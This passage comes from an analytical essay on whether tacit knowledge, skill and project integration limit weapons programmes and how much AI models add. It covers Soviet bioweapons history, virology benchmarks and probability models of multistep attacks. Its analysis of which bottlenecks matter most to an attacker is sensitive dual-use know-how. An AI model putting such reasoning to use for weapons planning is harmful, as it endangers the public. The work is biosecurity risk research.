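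She gives two reasons. The staff lacked some of the knowledge they needed, and gained it only when a team from the Russian institute came and worked alongside them. The protocols also did not suit the new site, where the equipment, people and surroundings were different. Adapting them took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that staff at another plant likewise could not produce a Soviet smallpox weapon until its designers came to help.

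This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the nuclear history, because the plant had the same documents and samples before and after people who had done the work came to visit. It is good evidence that the documents were not enough, but weaker evidence about what was missing. The visitors may have passed on manual skill or a trained eye, which Collins calls somatic knowledge and which the local staff could learn only by watching and practising. They may also have answered many simple questions that nobody had thought to cover in the protocols. Collins calls this relational knowledge, and a letter or a telephone call might have been enough to convey it. The three years of adaptation were different, because the visitors did not know what would work in that plant either, and the staff had to find out by experiment.

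Experienced biologists still had to learn weapons work. The Soviet institute known as Vector, set up in the 1970s, recruited accomplished virologists under a director famous for his work on smallpox. They spent about five years learning to do weapons work, trained by specialists from another institute. American weapons scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they took about two decades to feel they knew enough. The difference suggests that a good teacher saves many years, but the American programme also had other problems. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, mentions the American programme's low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisations.

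Experts may also be bad at judging how much they know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and at first he thought it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists did the same. Her questions may have pushed them in that direction, since people who look for obstacles tend to find them. But people do tend to overlook skills they use without thinking, which is a reason to be careful when an expert calls a task simple.

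### Vogel's laboratories

If skill moves mainly with people, even published, peaceful research should be hard to repeat from the paper alone. Kathleen Vogel, who trained as a biochemist and now studies how scientists work, examined a famous case from 2002, when researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus from commercially available materials, without using any part of a natural virus. Many people took this as proof that terrorists could do the same.

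Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, reports that the researchers bought their materials fairly easily but had difficulty with one preparation. It succeeded only after they had learned to recognise, by eye and other senses, when it was ready. Others who had the written protocol and free access to the materials, but not this experience, failed. Even among poliovirus specialists, few found the skill easy to learn.

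Esvelt argues that knowing the name of a dangerous virus is nearly enough because so many people could make it. Vogel's case suggests that fewer people could than a reader of the published paper would suppose. But she was writing in 2013 about an experiment from 2002, so her evidence cannot show how many people have the skill now or whether later methods still require it.

Vogel also describes how the J. Craig Venter Institute built the genome of a small bacterium, which it announced in 2008. Ten researchers worked on it for several years, with help from three companies that specialise in making DNA. Vogel rightly uses this to show how much teamwork such a project takes. The companies' role also shows that a laboratory can sometimes buy a service instead of learning a skill. What a group can do therefore depends on what it could hire others to do, as well as on what its members know.

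In 2012 Vogel helped arrange a workshop in London where two speakers disagreed about how fast biotechnology spreads. Gerald Epstein, then a US homeland security official, described a revolution in which materials, information and equipment become steadily cheaper and easier to get. The sociologist Paul Martin described a slow evolution. He drew on studies that had followed particular technologies for twenty or thirty years, and found that a new one typically took 35 years to mature and become useful. Vogel sided with Martin, but his 35-year figure comes from commercial biotechnology, and someone planning an attack does not need a reliable product or a profit. Vogel admits that much about how these techniques spread is still unknown. NC State's *The Devil's in the Details*, an account of her later work, also reports that she did not think synthetic biology was ripe for terrorists to exploit,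 but found large gaps in what anyone knew about everyday laboratory work in the field.

The question became urgent for governments when the Soviet Union collapsed and they feared that its weapons scientists would sell their services abroad. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel pointed out that little was understood about how such knowledge would spread. If much of it was held collectively by teams, a country that hired one scientist would gain only part of the team's ability. But the Stepnogorsk case suggests that a few of the right people can make previously unusable documents usable, so governments had good reason to worry about where the scientists went.

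### How far the history goes

This evidence comes from a small number of programmes, and from what their members chose to record or were willing to say decades later. A programme also needs more than skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other needs for a nuclear weapon, including money, computing power, processing plants and institutions able to manage a large construction project. When a programme runs late, it is hard to tell which of these factors caused the delay.

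Secrecy makes know-how even harder to pass on, because people learn by talking to one another and secret programmes restrict who may talk to whom. Eden describes how rigid planning, political interference and secrecy in the Soviet Union led staff to concentrate on correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. Bad management may therefore explain some of the delay at Soviet plants. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Three people sharing a room would have to hide from the police but could talk freely to one another, so they would avoid some of what slowed the Soviet scientists.

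Slow programmes can also succeed. Eden notes that the Soviet Union, despite its inefficiency, reportedly produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without necessarily stopping them. A state can tolerate a five-year delay, but a few people with little money may give up or get caught in that time.

They may also be attempting something easier. Stepnogorsk was meant to produce on an industrial scale, and most nuclear programmes wanted an arsenal, with the first bomb as a step towards better ones. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group that had somehow obtained nuclear material could make a crude bomb with ordinary equipment. Edward Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which held that such a group could succeed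 but would need people with direct experience in several fields. Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device, made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They added that South Africa had to some extent done this.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme suggests that better equipment does not remove the need for skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought advanced machines from Western companies, collected the published literature and obtained relevant computer programs, but after some fifteen years it still had no bomb. Inspectors identified a shortage of skilled people as the programme's main weakness. Nobody who had used the machines for this purpose came with them, so Iraqi engineers had to work out the rest themselves. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed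 Iraq's reactor and forced the programme onto a harder route.

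## How much know-how can be put into words

If someone who had used the machines had come to Iraq with them, that person could probably have told the engineers much of the know-how they lacked. Some researchers think that most of the know-how behind weapons is also unwritten but could be written down. If they are right, a chatbot that has absorbed much of the scientific literature and can answer follow-up questions might supply a lot of it.

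### A self-taught bomber

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that analysts should stop assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. RAND, an American policy research institute, published the final version on December 31, 2025.

Their argument depends partly on how they define tacit knowledge. They count knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily put it into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody has done so, as a commentary on the paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), explains. They then divide what others call tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that people can describe these in words, in which case a model might be able to as well.

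Brent and McKelvey's main counterexample is the Norwegian far-right terrorist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training or teacher and relied heavily on what he found online, yet he carried out difficult chemistry and built a working bomb. He also kept notes, which they used to work out what his success had required. They judge his work to be easily more complex than the laboratory techniques that biologists use with animal viruses, and reason that a similar person could learn those techniques too.

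The case shows that dangerous technical work does not always take an apprenticeship, but it is weaker evidence that know-how can be put into words. According to the commentary, the bomber's notes make clear that following written instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives to suit his circumstances, and he repeatedly ran into problems he had not expected. He seems to have acquired much of his know-how by practice, and his case mainly shows that one determined person can do this alone. That is worrying, but the need to practise remains an obstacle, because someone who is still practising can fail, get hurt or get caught.

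It is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because the man succeeded. Nobody has a good count of the people who tried something similar and gave up. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that biological agents are sensitive to handling and their surroundings, and that the American and Soviet programmes both had contamination problems they could not always overcome.

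Brent and McKelvey then discussed making poliovirus in the laboratory with three AI models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They also thought AI companies had underestimated the risk, partly because the companies assumed tacit knowledge would be a barrier.

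Vogel used poliovirus to argue nearly the opposite, because people without the experience had failed even with the written protocol. Both findings can be true, since Brent and McKelvey examined whether a model could give the right advice and Vogel examined whether people could act on it. Conversations alone cannot show whether a beginner would do better with a model than with a printed protocol. A beginner might, since a model can respond when something goes wrong.

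### What a beginner cannot check

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as techniques and tips that someone could write down. Her criticism applies fairly well to Brent and McKelvey. She agrees that such tips exist and that scientists exchange them when they work side by side, but she thinks some personal skill is unconscious. A scientist may do something essential without realising it, and a colleague may pick it up over months of shared work without either of them noticing. The scientist then cannot write the skill down, and a beginner does not know to ask a chatbot about it.

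Her most practical objection is that AI-written protocols and advice can contain critical errors that a beginner does not know enough to spot. There is good evidence for this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the conversations from the 153-person laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. But it also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If models become accurate enough, it will matter less that beginners cannot check them.

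However, a driver who has taken a wrong turn usually finds out within minutes, while a beginner in a laboratory may not find out for weeks that something has gone wrong, and may then be unable to tell whether the advice was bad or they followed it badly.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about local conditions would still apply to a model that never made a factual error. Instructions that suit one laboratory can fail in another, as they did at Stepnogorsk. A model's information about a particular laboratory is limited to what the user tells or shows it. A beginner answering its questions may describe the wrong thing, or leave out the detail that matters because it looked normal.

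If no member of a team has all of its communal knowledge, no member could write it all down, and a model could not have learned it from text. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that some know-how also lies in an organisation's habits and in how it divides up the work. The Norwegian case is a partial counterexample, because one man did everything from the first plan to the attack. But he built only one bomb, while her examples come from state programmes that wanted to produce weapons in quantity, which is a much larger job.

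### Weeks or years

People were making a milder form of Brent and McKelvey's argument well before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, found that information and communications technology had contributed to the "partial erosion" of some aspects of tacit knowledge. Their claim carries some weight because they think tacit knowledge gets too little attention in discussions of biological weapons.

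A video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in writing, and a beginner who is stuck can ask a stranger on a forum. But the person in the video cannot see what the viewer's hands are doing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such technology helps pass on only what people can say or show, and leaves unconscious and shared knowledge about as hard to pass on as before.

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, ranked laboratory skills by difficulty, from routine execution to expert judgement. They focus more on how long a skill takes to learn than on whether anyone could write it down.

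| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accuse critics of lumping all of these into one barrier, making it look harder to cross than it is. In their view, the scholarly literature's claims about tacit knowledge apply mostly to expert judgement, at the bottom of the table. They accept that this is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

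To show that basic skills are common, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. Each year about 7,500 students enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms, and some of them are still at school. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

These figures show that people without unusual talent can learn laboratory work. They are less informative about someone learning alone and in secret, because most of those students had teachers, a working laboratory and classmates to ask. The teenagers at home are a closer comparison, but there are far fewer of them. But if Jia and colleagues are right that the manual techniques take weeks rather than days to learn without supervision, the lack of a teacher would not stop many people at that stage.

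They agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley more than their tone suggests. They estimate that learning to adjust a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and she thinks every new site requires this skill. The two sides disagree about whether the easiest harmful project would require it. Neither can easily prove its case in public, because a convincing proof would have to describe the project in some detail.

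This difference affects how much an AI model could help. If weeks of practice are enough, a model may save only a few weeks. It would change much more if the project also needs judgement that people take years to develop, and the model could supply it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an AI research nonprofit, published a test of whether models have this sort of judgement. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model or a person can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. Its designers left out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which include an image, since virologists often have to judge an experiment by how it looks.

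Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each scenario represents a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the researchers got a human score for comparison by giving experts questions from their own sub-fields, excluding any those experts had helped write or review. The experts could use the internet.

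The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the same questions, according to the announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had beaten the typical expert before o3 did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, did better than about three-quarters of the experts.

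Specialists get nearly four in five questions wrong in their own field, largely because of the format. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 75% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time scores about 44%. So a model can score nearly twice as high as an expert by being moderately better on each statement, and a low score does not mean that an expert's advice is mostly wrong.

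The reliance on consensus also complicates the comparison. An expert who disagrees with the official answer may be mistaken, or may be describing what works in their own laboratory. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about local conditions, some experts should disagree for the second reason, and the test counts their answers as errors. A model trained on writing from many laboratories may predict the consensus better than any one specialist.

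Scores have risen considerably since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, compared with 21.6% for experts. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably explain little of the result. But progress has slowed. GPT-6.2 Astra was only about three percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests. These scores exclude questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than how much of it the public can get.

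The VCT results support much of Brent and McKelvey's case. Troubleshooting an experiment is a central example of expert judgement, which Jia and colleagues say takes years to acquire. Models now give written troubleshooting advice that is more accurate than that of most specialists under the same conditions, so it is hard to argue that this kind of know-how cannot be written down.

But in each question, a virologist has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them clearly. A beginner has to do this before a model can help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models did much worse than 2026 models when participants' questions were poorly written. Newer models may therefore make up for some of a beginner's confusion, but they cannot make up for a detail that the beginner never noticed.

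### Reading raw results

A beginner could avoid some of this difficulty by asking the model to interpret the raw results. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that test how well models can read such results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. These may be clearer than what people see in everyday work, which includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

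OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model receives material such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies on plates. It has to interpret this material, find mistakes and decide whether the evidence is good enough to support a conclusion. With a setting that allows extra reasoning, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%.

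Some of the remaining errors are basic. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw that the samples fell into two groups, but it mixed them up and chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted blank spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that better scores do not mean that the models can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. It says they need to improve at reading images, checking controls (the comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked) and applying results to the experiment at hand.

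Counting colonies is near the easy end of Jia and colleagues' range of skills, and diagnosing an unfamiliar failure is at the hard end. For models, the order seems to be partly reversed. This could suit a beginner, who can learn to count colonies in an afternoon and ask the model for the judgement that takes years to develop. But the model's judgement depends on accurate observations, and a beginner who also relies on it to count the colonies will sometimes get confident advice based on a wrong count.

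Another test, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), had models direct experiments as well as read results. According to DeepTech深科技, it connected seven models to two automated laboratories. The models proposed harmless mixtures, machines made them, and the models used the measurements to choose what to try next. The test included 4,079 real experiments. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 out of 100 at finding good mixtures in simulation, but about 16 on real equipment.

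The designers also made the equipment slightly inaccurate partway through some runs, without telling the models. The models got back on target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one run, Claude repeated an earlier mixture, saw that the result had changed and correctly concluded that something in the system had shifted. Despite this diagnosis, it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to noise and never recovered. This is a small version of the problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, in which a method that worked before stops working because the conditions are different.

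Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, found a similar gap. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics, hid what each laboratory had decided, and asked AI agents to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. This may understate their ability, since a laboratory's actual choice was not necessarily the only good one. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, however, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Ryle's regress argument depended on the same point, that a person can know a truth and still fail to apply it when it is needed. An expert working with one of these agents could often supply the missing hint, but a beginner usually could not.

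## Planning and integration: making all the steps work together

The AI agents that understood earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one were poor planners. Poor planning can also make a weapons project fail. Even if all the facts are in print and all the skills exist somewhere, the project will fail if nobody chooses a workable route, or if the people responsible for different stages cannot make them fit together. On this view, an attacker most needs the ability to take a project from beginning to end.

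### The stages after the first

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most assessments of new technology consider only whether it would help one person or a small group design a biological agent, which is just the first stage of making a weapon. Each later stage needs different skills and exposes a living agent to new conditions that can ruin it. Both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed at intermediate stages. A shortage of skilled people or supplies at one stage can also disrupt the others.

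She wants analysts to ask which stage a technology speeds up, whether it helps beyond that stage, what complications it brings, and whether people need new expertise to use it. A tool that halves the time for the first stage may achieve little if the project gets stuck at the next one.

Money does not solve the problem either. In her book on these programmes, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts Soviet spending at an estimated $35 billion over sixty years and finds the results disappointing for that sum. Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million on two biological weapons and failed at every stage. But the cult is a poor example of failed integration, because it never completed any of the stages it would have had to integrate.

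Her argument also depends on how many stages a project needs. She mostly studied states that wanted reliable military weapons, while Esvelt described a project with only two requirements, knowing which virus to make and getting a sample of it. If he is right, much of the integration she describes would be unnecessary, but her account implies that his two requirements leave out most of the work.

### Planning a bakery and running one

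One person can make a plan alone, as a consultant could plan a bakery's morning from an office. Integration happens in the bakery, while people are working. For example, the person mixing the dough notices that it is rising slowly and tells the person at the oven, who moves another batch forward. Or someone discovers that the new trays do not fit the old racks. The consultant could not have included either problem in the plan, because nobody knew about them until work began.

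AI could therefore affect planning and integration differently. A plan consists of choices that people can put into words, so a model that planned well could plan for anyone who asked, although models have so far been weaker at strategic judgement than at answering questions. Integration takes people, time and a place to work, but a model might reduce the need for it by letting one person do what would otherwise take several specialists who have to talk to one another. The Norwegian bomber had no colleagues to coordinate, though someone who works alone must also be good enough at every step.

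Large engineering projects employ systems engineers, who follow the work from start to finish and keep the teams coordinated. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the Soviet authorities deliberately avoided direct links between parts of their biological weapons programme, to limit what any one person knew. The teams then had great trouble moving from small samples to large-scale production. Coordination mattered even in Iraq's programme, which involved only about a hundred people.

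This is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours policies that disrupt a programme's organisation. Export controls, for example, force a covert programme to buy equipment from several sources, and the pieces may not work together. The staff then have to do more experiments, which expose gaps in what they know. Inspections can help even when the inspectors catch nobody. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, she writes, the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead people to stop work, move equipment and perhaps destroy documents. Both policies work mainly by making it harder for the staff to carry out their plans, and neither takes information away from a programme except where people destroy documents.

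### Five steps at even odds

Simple arithmetic shows how facts, skill and planning affect a project's chances. Suppose a project has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The project succeeds only if every step does, so its chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. The table shows how this figure changes when one thing changes.

| Project | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| Five steps at 50% each | 3.1% |
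| One of the five raised to 90% | 5.6% |
| All five raised to 70% | 16.8% |
| A different route with three steps at 50% each | 12.5% |
| A second try at each of the five steps | 23.7% |
| One step impossible for lack of a fact | 0% |

Guarding facts works best in the case shown in the last row, where a step depends on a fact that has no substitute and no amount of skill or planning can make up for its absence. But few facts are this hard to replace. If the people involved can use another fact that works half as well, the chance of success at that step falls from 50% to 25%, and the project's chance falls from 3.1% to 1.6%. Withholding the fact is still worth doing, but it only halves the danger.

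Perfect skill at one step only doubles the project's chance of success, to 6.25%, because the other four steps remain as hard as before. A moderate improvement at all five steps raises it much more. Someone might therefore gain more from an adviser who is fairly good at everything than from a specialist in one technique, and a general-purpose chatbot is more like the generalist.

Planning can improve a project's odds without making anyone better at any step. Finding a three-step route quadruples the chance of success. A second try at each step raises it more than sevenfold, but someone has to notice the failure and have kept enough time and material to try again.

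This does not prove that planning matters most, because the table leaves out how hard each improvement is to get, and a three-step route may not exist. The order of the improvements also depends on the starting point. A beginner with a 10% chance at each of five steps has one chance in 100,000 of completing all five. A second try at each step improves that to about one in 4,000, but a three-step route improves it to one in 1,000, so avoiding steps may help a beginner more than repeating them.

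The time a project takes matters as well as its chance of success. Suppose that each of the five steps takes a month and has a 50% chance of success. Someone who notices a failure at once and can repeat just the failed step will need ten months on average. Someone who notices at once but has to start again from the beginning will need 62. Someone who can't tell until the end whether a step has failed will need 160 months, more than thirteen years. All three have the same facts and the same skill at each step, but they differ in how soon they recognise a failure and how much of their work they can save. A model that could reliably recognise failures early would save a beginner a lot of time, if the beginner could show it what had happened.

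### The O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The name comes from the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind destroyed it.

Kremer considers a product that takes *n* tasks. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

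*E(y) = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*

where *B* is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, a small difference in skill becomes a large difference in output. If everyone in a ten-task firm has a skill of 0.95, about 60% of the product's value survives, but at 0.85 only about 20% does.

Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones, just as a restaurant cannot replace a good chef with two poor ones. Similarly, a weapons programme would not fix a weak step by hiring more people of the same ability. Skill at one task is also worth more when the other tasks go well, so firms whose workers are already good will pay the most for another good one. In the earlier bakery example, a sound recipe likewise gave the professional far more extra loaves than the beginner. Help with a single step is therefore most dangerous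 when it goes to people who can already do the others.

In one version of the theory, workers do the tasks in sequence and discard defective items along the way. The best workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint about assessments that cover only the first stage, where a failure wastes the least work.

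Kremer's definition of skill also covers partial damage. A worker with a skill of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty or take 5% off the value of every product. The five-step calculation understates the danger because it counts only complete success, and a crude weapon that falls far short of the plan could still kill people.

### Are the steps really independent?

The table treats the steps as independent, but in a real project they often are not, because the same people do several of them. Suppose that half of those who try have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but now about 29.5% of attempts succeed, more than nine times as many as before. Nearly all these successes come from the capable half.

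Second tries also help less in this mixed group. They raise the success rate from 29.5% to 47.6%, because the capable people seldom needed them and the others usually fail again. Even 47.6% may be too high, since a person who failed because of a misunderstanding will probably repeat the mistake unless someone points it out.

Poor integration makes the steps dependent in a different way, because one step can succeed by its own standards and still produce something that the next step cannot use. If each of the four handovers between the five steps had an 80% chance of going well, all four would go well only 41% of the time. A team that was certain to complete every step would still fail in about six projects out of ten, and the original 3.1% would fall to 1.3%. The 80% is invented, as nobody has measured this figure for a weapons programme, but the calculation shows how a team could have all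 the facts and skills it needs and still be more likely to fail than succeed.

So the simple multiplication underestimates the number of successes when ability varies a lot from person to person, and overestimates it when the steps fit together badly.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological disaster as a chain of independent steps to estimate who would most likely cause it. They assumed that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak. They also assumed that an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with power at first, then steeply, and then levelling off. Under these assumptions, the disaster is more likely to come from a powerful actor, despite how few there are. But with fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

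An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose one government has a 90% chance of completing each step, and a hundred individuals have a 30% chance each. With five steps, the government succeeds 59% of the time, while the hundred individuals together can expect about 0.24 successes, so the government is the greater danger. With three steps, the government succeeds 73% of the time, but the individuals can expect 2.7 successes, so they are the greater danger. Each step removed triples an individual's chance of success relative to the government's. A technology that removes a step altogether could therefore change which group is the greater danger, while one that makes a step slightly easier for everyone might not.

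Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. Montague's reply, *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), argued that one step towards a globally catastrophic agent is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the ones before it, so only well-resourced groups that deliberately set out to do harm could succeed. He supported this estimate with reasoning rather than measurement.

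If the steps are even roughly that unequal, help with the easy ones adds little to the chance of success. Suppose four steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fifth has a 1% chance, so the project succeeds about 0.7% of the time. Making all four easy steps certain raises this only to 1%, while raising the hard step from 1% to 10% raises it to 6.6%. An analyst who tests a model only on an easy step could therefore find a large improvement that barely affects the project's chance of success, and miss a small improvement on the hard step that raises it much more.

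Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, applied the multiplication to results from one of OpenAI's trials. Participants, some with a chatbot and some without, had written answers to five tasks that roughly matched the steps of such a chain. Walsh treated the experts' scores for these answers as chances of success, drew from them at random 10,000 times, and multiplied the draws across the five tasks. The estimated chance of completing all five steps was about 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it, although OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference.

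Small gains do compound in this way. If a chatbot raises the chance of success at each of five steps by a little over a quarter, the overall chance more than triples. But multiplying the scores also magnifies any part of the difference at each task that was due to luck in who joined which group. A score for a written answer also doesn't measure the chance of success in a laboratory, and Walsh separates the ability to develop a plan from the ability to carry it out. He presents the figures as an exercise and warns that such chains can oversimplify what they describe.

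None of these calculations includes how often people try. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which models risks from cyberattacks, multiplies the frequency of attacks by their probability of success and the harm each would do. It divides frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI might increase either. The number of attempts matters because someone with a 3.1% chance each time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. Few people could make 22 attempts if each took years and risked arrest, but many could if each took an hour.

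### When public facts add up to a secret

Governments have worried for decades about what people can learn by combining harmless facts. U.S. presidents have set the rules for classified information since 1951, as the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives people a right to request government records, exempts information that officials have properly classified under those rules.

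The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. They can do this only if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials should not usually classify compilations of unclassified items. His main reason was that an adversary who can get every item can also put them together. If the compilation would reveal a secret, he thought, officials should have classified at least one important item from the start. He gives a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is classified, and nobody has settled how to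 treat a list of 23 or 499.

Quist made an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something. An expert who picks out the reliable facts from a larger collection, or comments on their accuracy, has contributed new information, which officials can classify if it is sensitive. The distinction applies quite well to chatbots. Listing public papers is work that a clerk could do, but a chatbot that correctly identifies the trustworthy ones supplies judgement that the reader may not have.

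Quist did not think that effort alone justified classifying a compilation. This makes sense for an adversary like a foreign government with plenty of analysts, but is less convincing for one person who might give up before finishing the search.

Courts have often accepted a similar idea, which lawyers call the mosaic theory: pieces of information that are of little use separately can become significant when combined. In 1978 a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". Quist describes another case from that year, in which a court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its policy studies, including their unclassified titles. Officials argued that the chronological list would show foreign analysts what worried the government and when.

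Four years later, a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under Army regulations, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. A lower court ordered the Army to release them all, pointing out that different people could ask for the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early. An appeals court sided with the Army, partly because judges usually defer to an agency's reading of its own rules.

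Government lawyers have used the theory more often since September 11, 2001, according to Just Security. It has also appeared in arguments for privacy. Two Supreme Court justices, Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor, have supported some version of it for deciding when surveillance goes too far, because monitoring a person for months can reveal much more than observing one trip to the shops.

The best-known criticism is David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but argues that officials have used it to make claims that nobody can disprove. Almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic. To test a claim that a particular fact is one, a judge would need to know what the other pieces are and what picture they make, which is what the officials want to keep secret. The theory can therefore justify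 withholding nearly anything, and Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely than they have.

Others share this concern. Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer, finds the theory uncontroversial as a fact, but points out in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that people usually offer it as an argument. Charles Davis, who studies government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that he was disturbed by how many agencies were using the theory to keep information from the public.

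Secrecy law is also a limited guide to dangerous projects. The executive order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it does not cover a summary that a private person or a chatbot makes from published papers. It also deals only with what someone could learn from a compilation. People who read a complete set of documents may have a plan but, as at Stepnogorsk, still be unable to carry it out. Pozen's criticism, though, applies beyond government. A company that watches for harmless-looking questions that add up to a harmful project could refuse almost any question about biology on the same grounds, and its users could not show that it was wrong.

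## What AI adds on paper: knowledge tests and written plans

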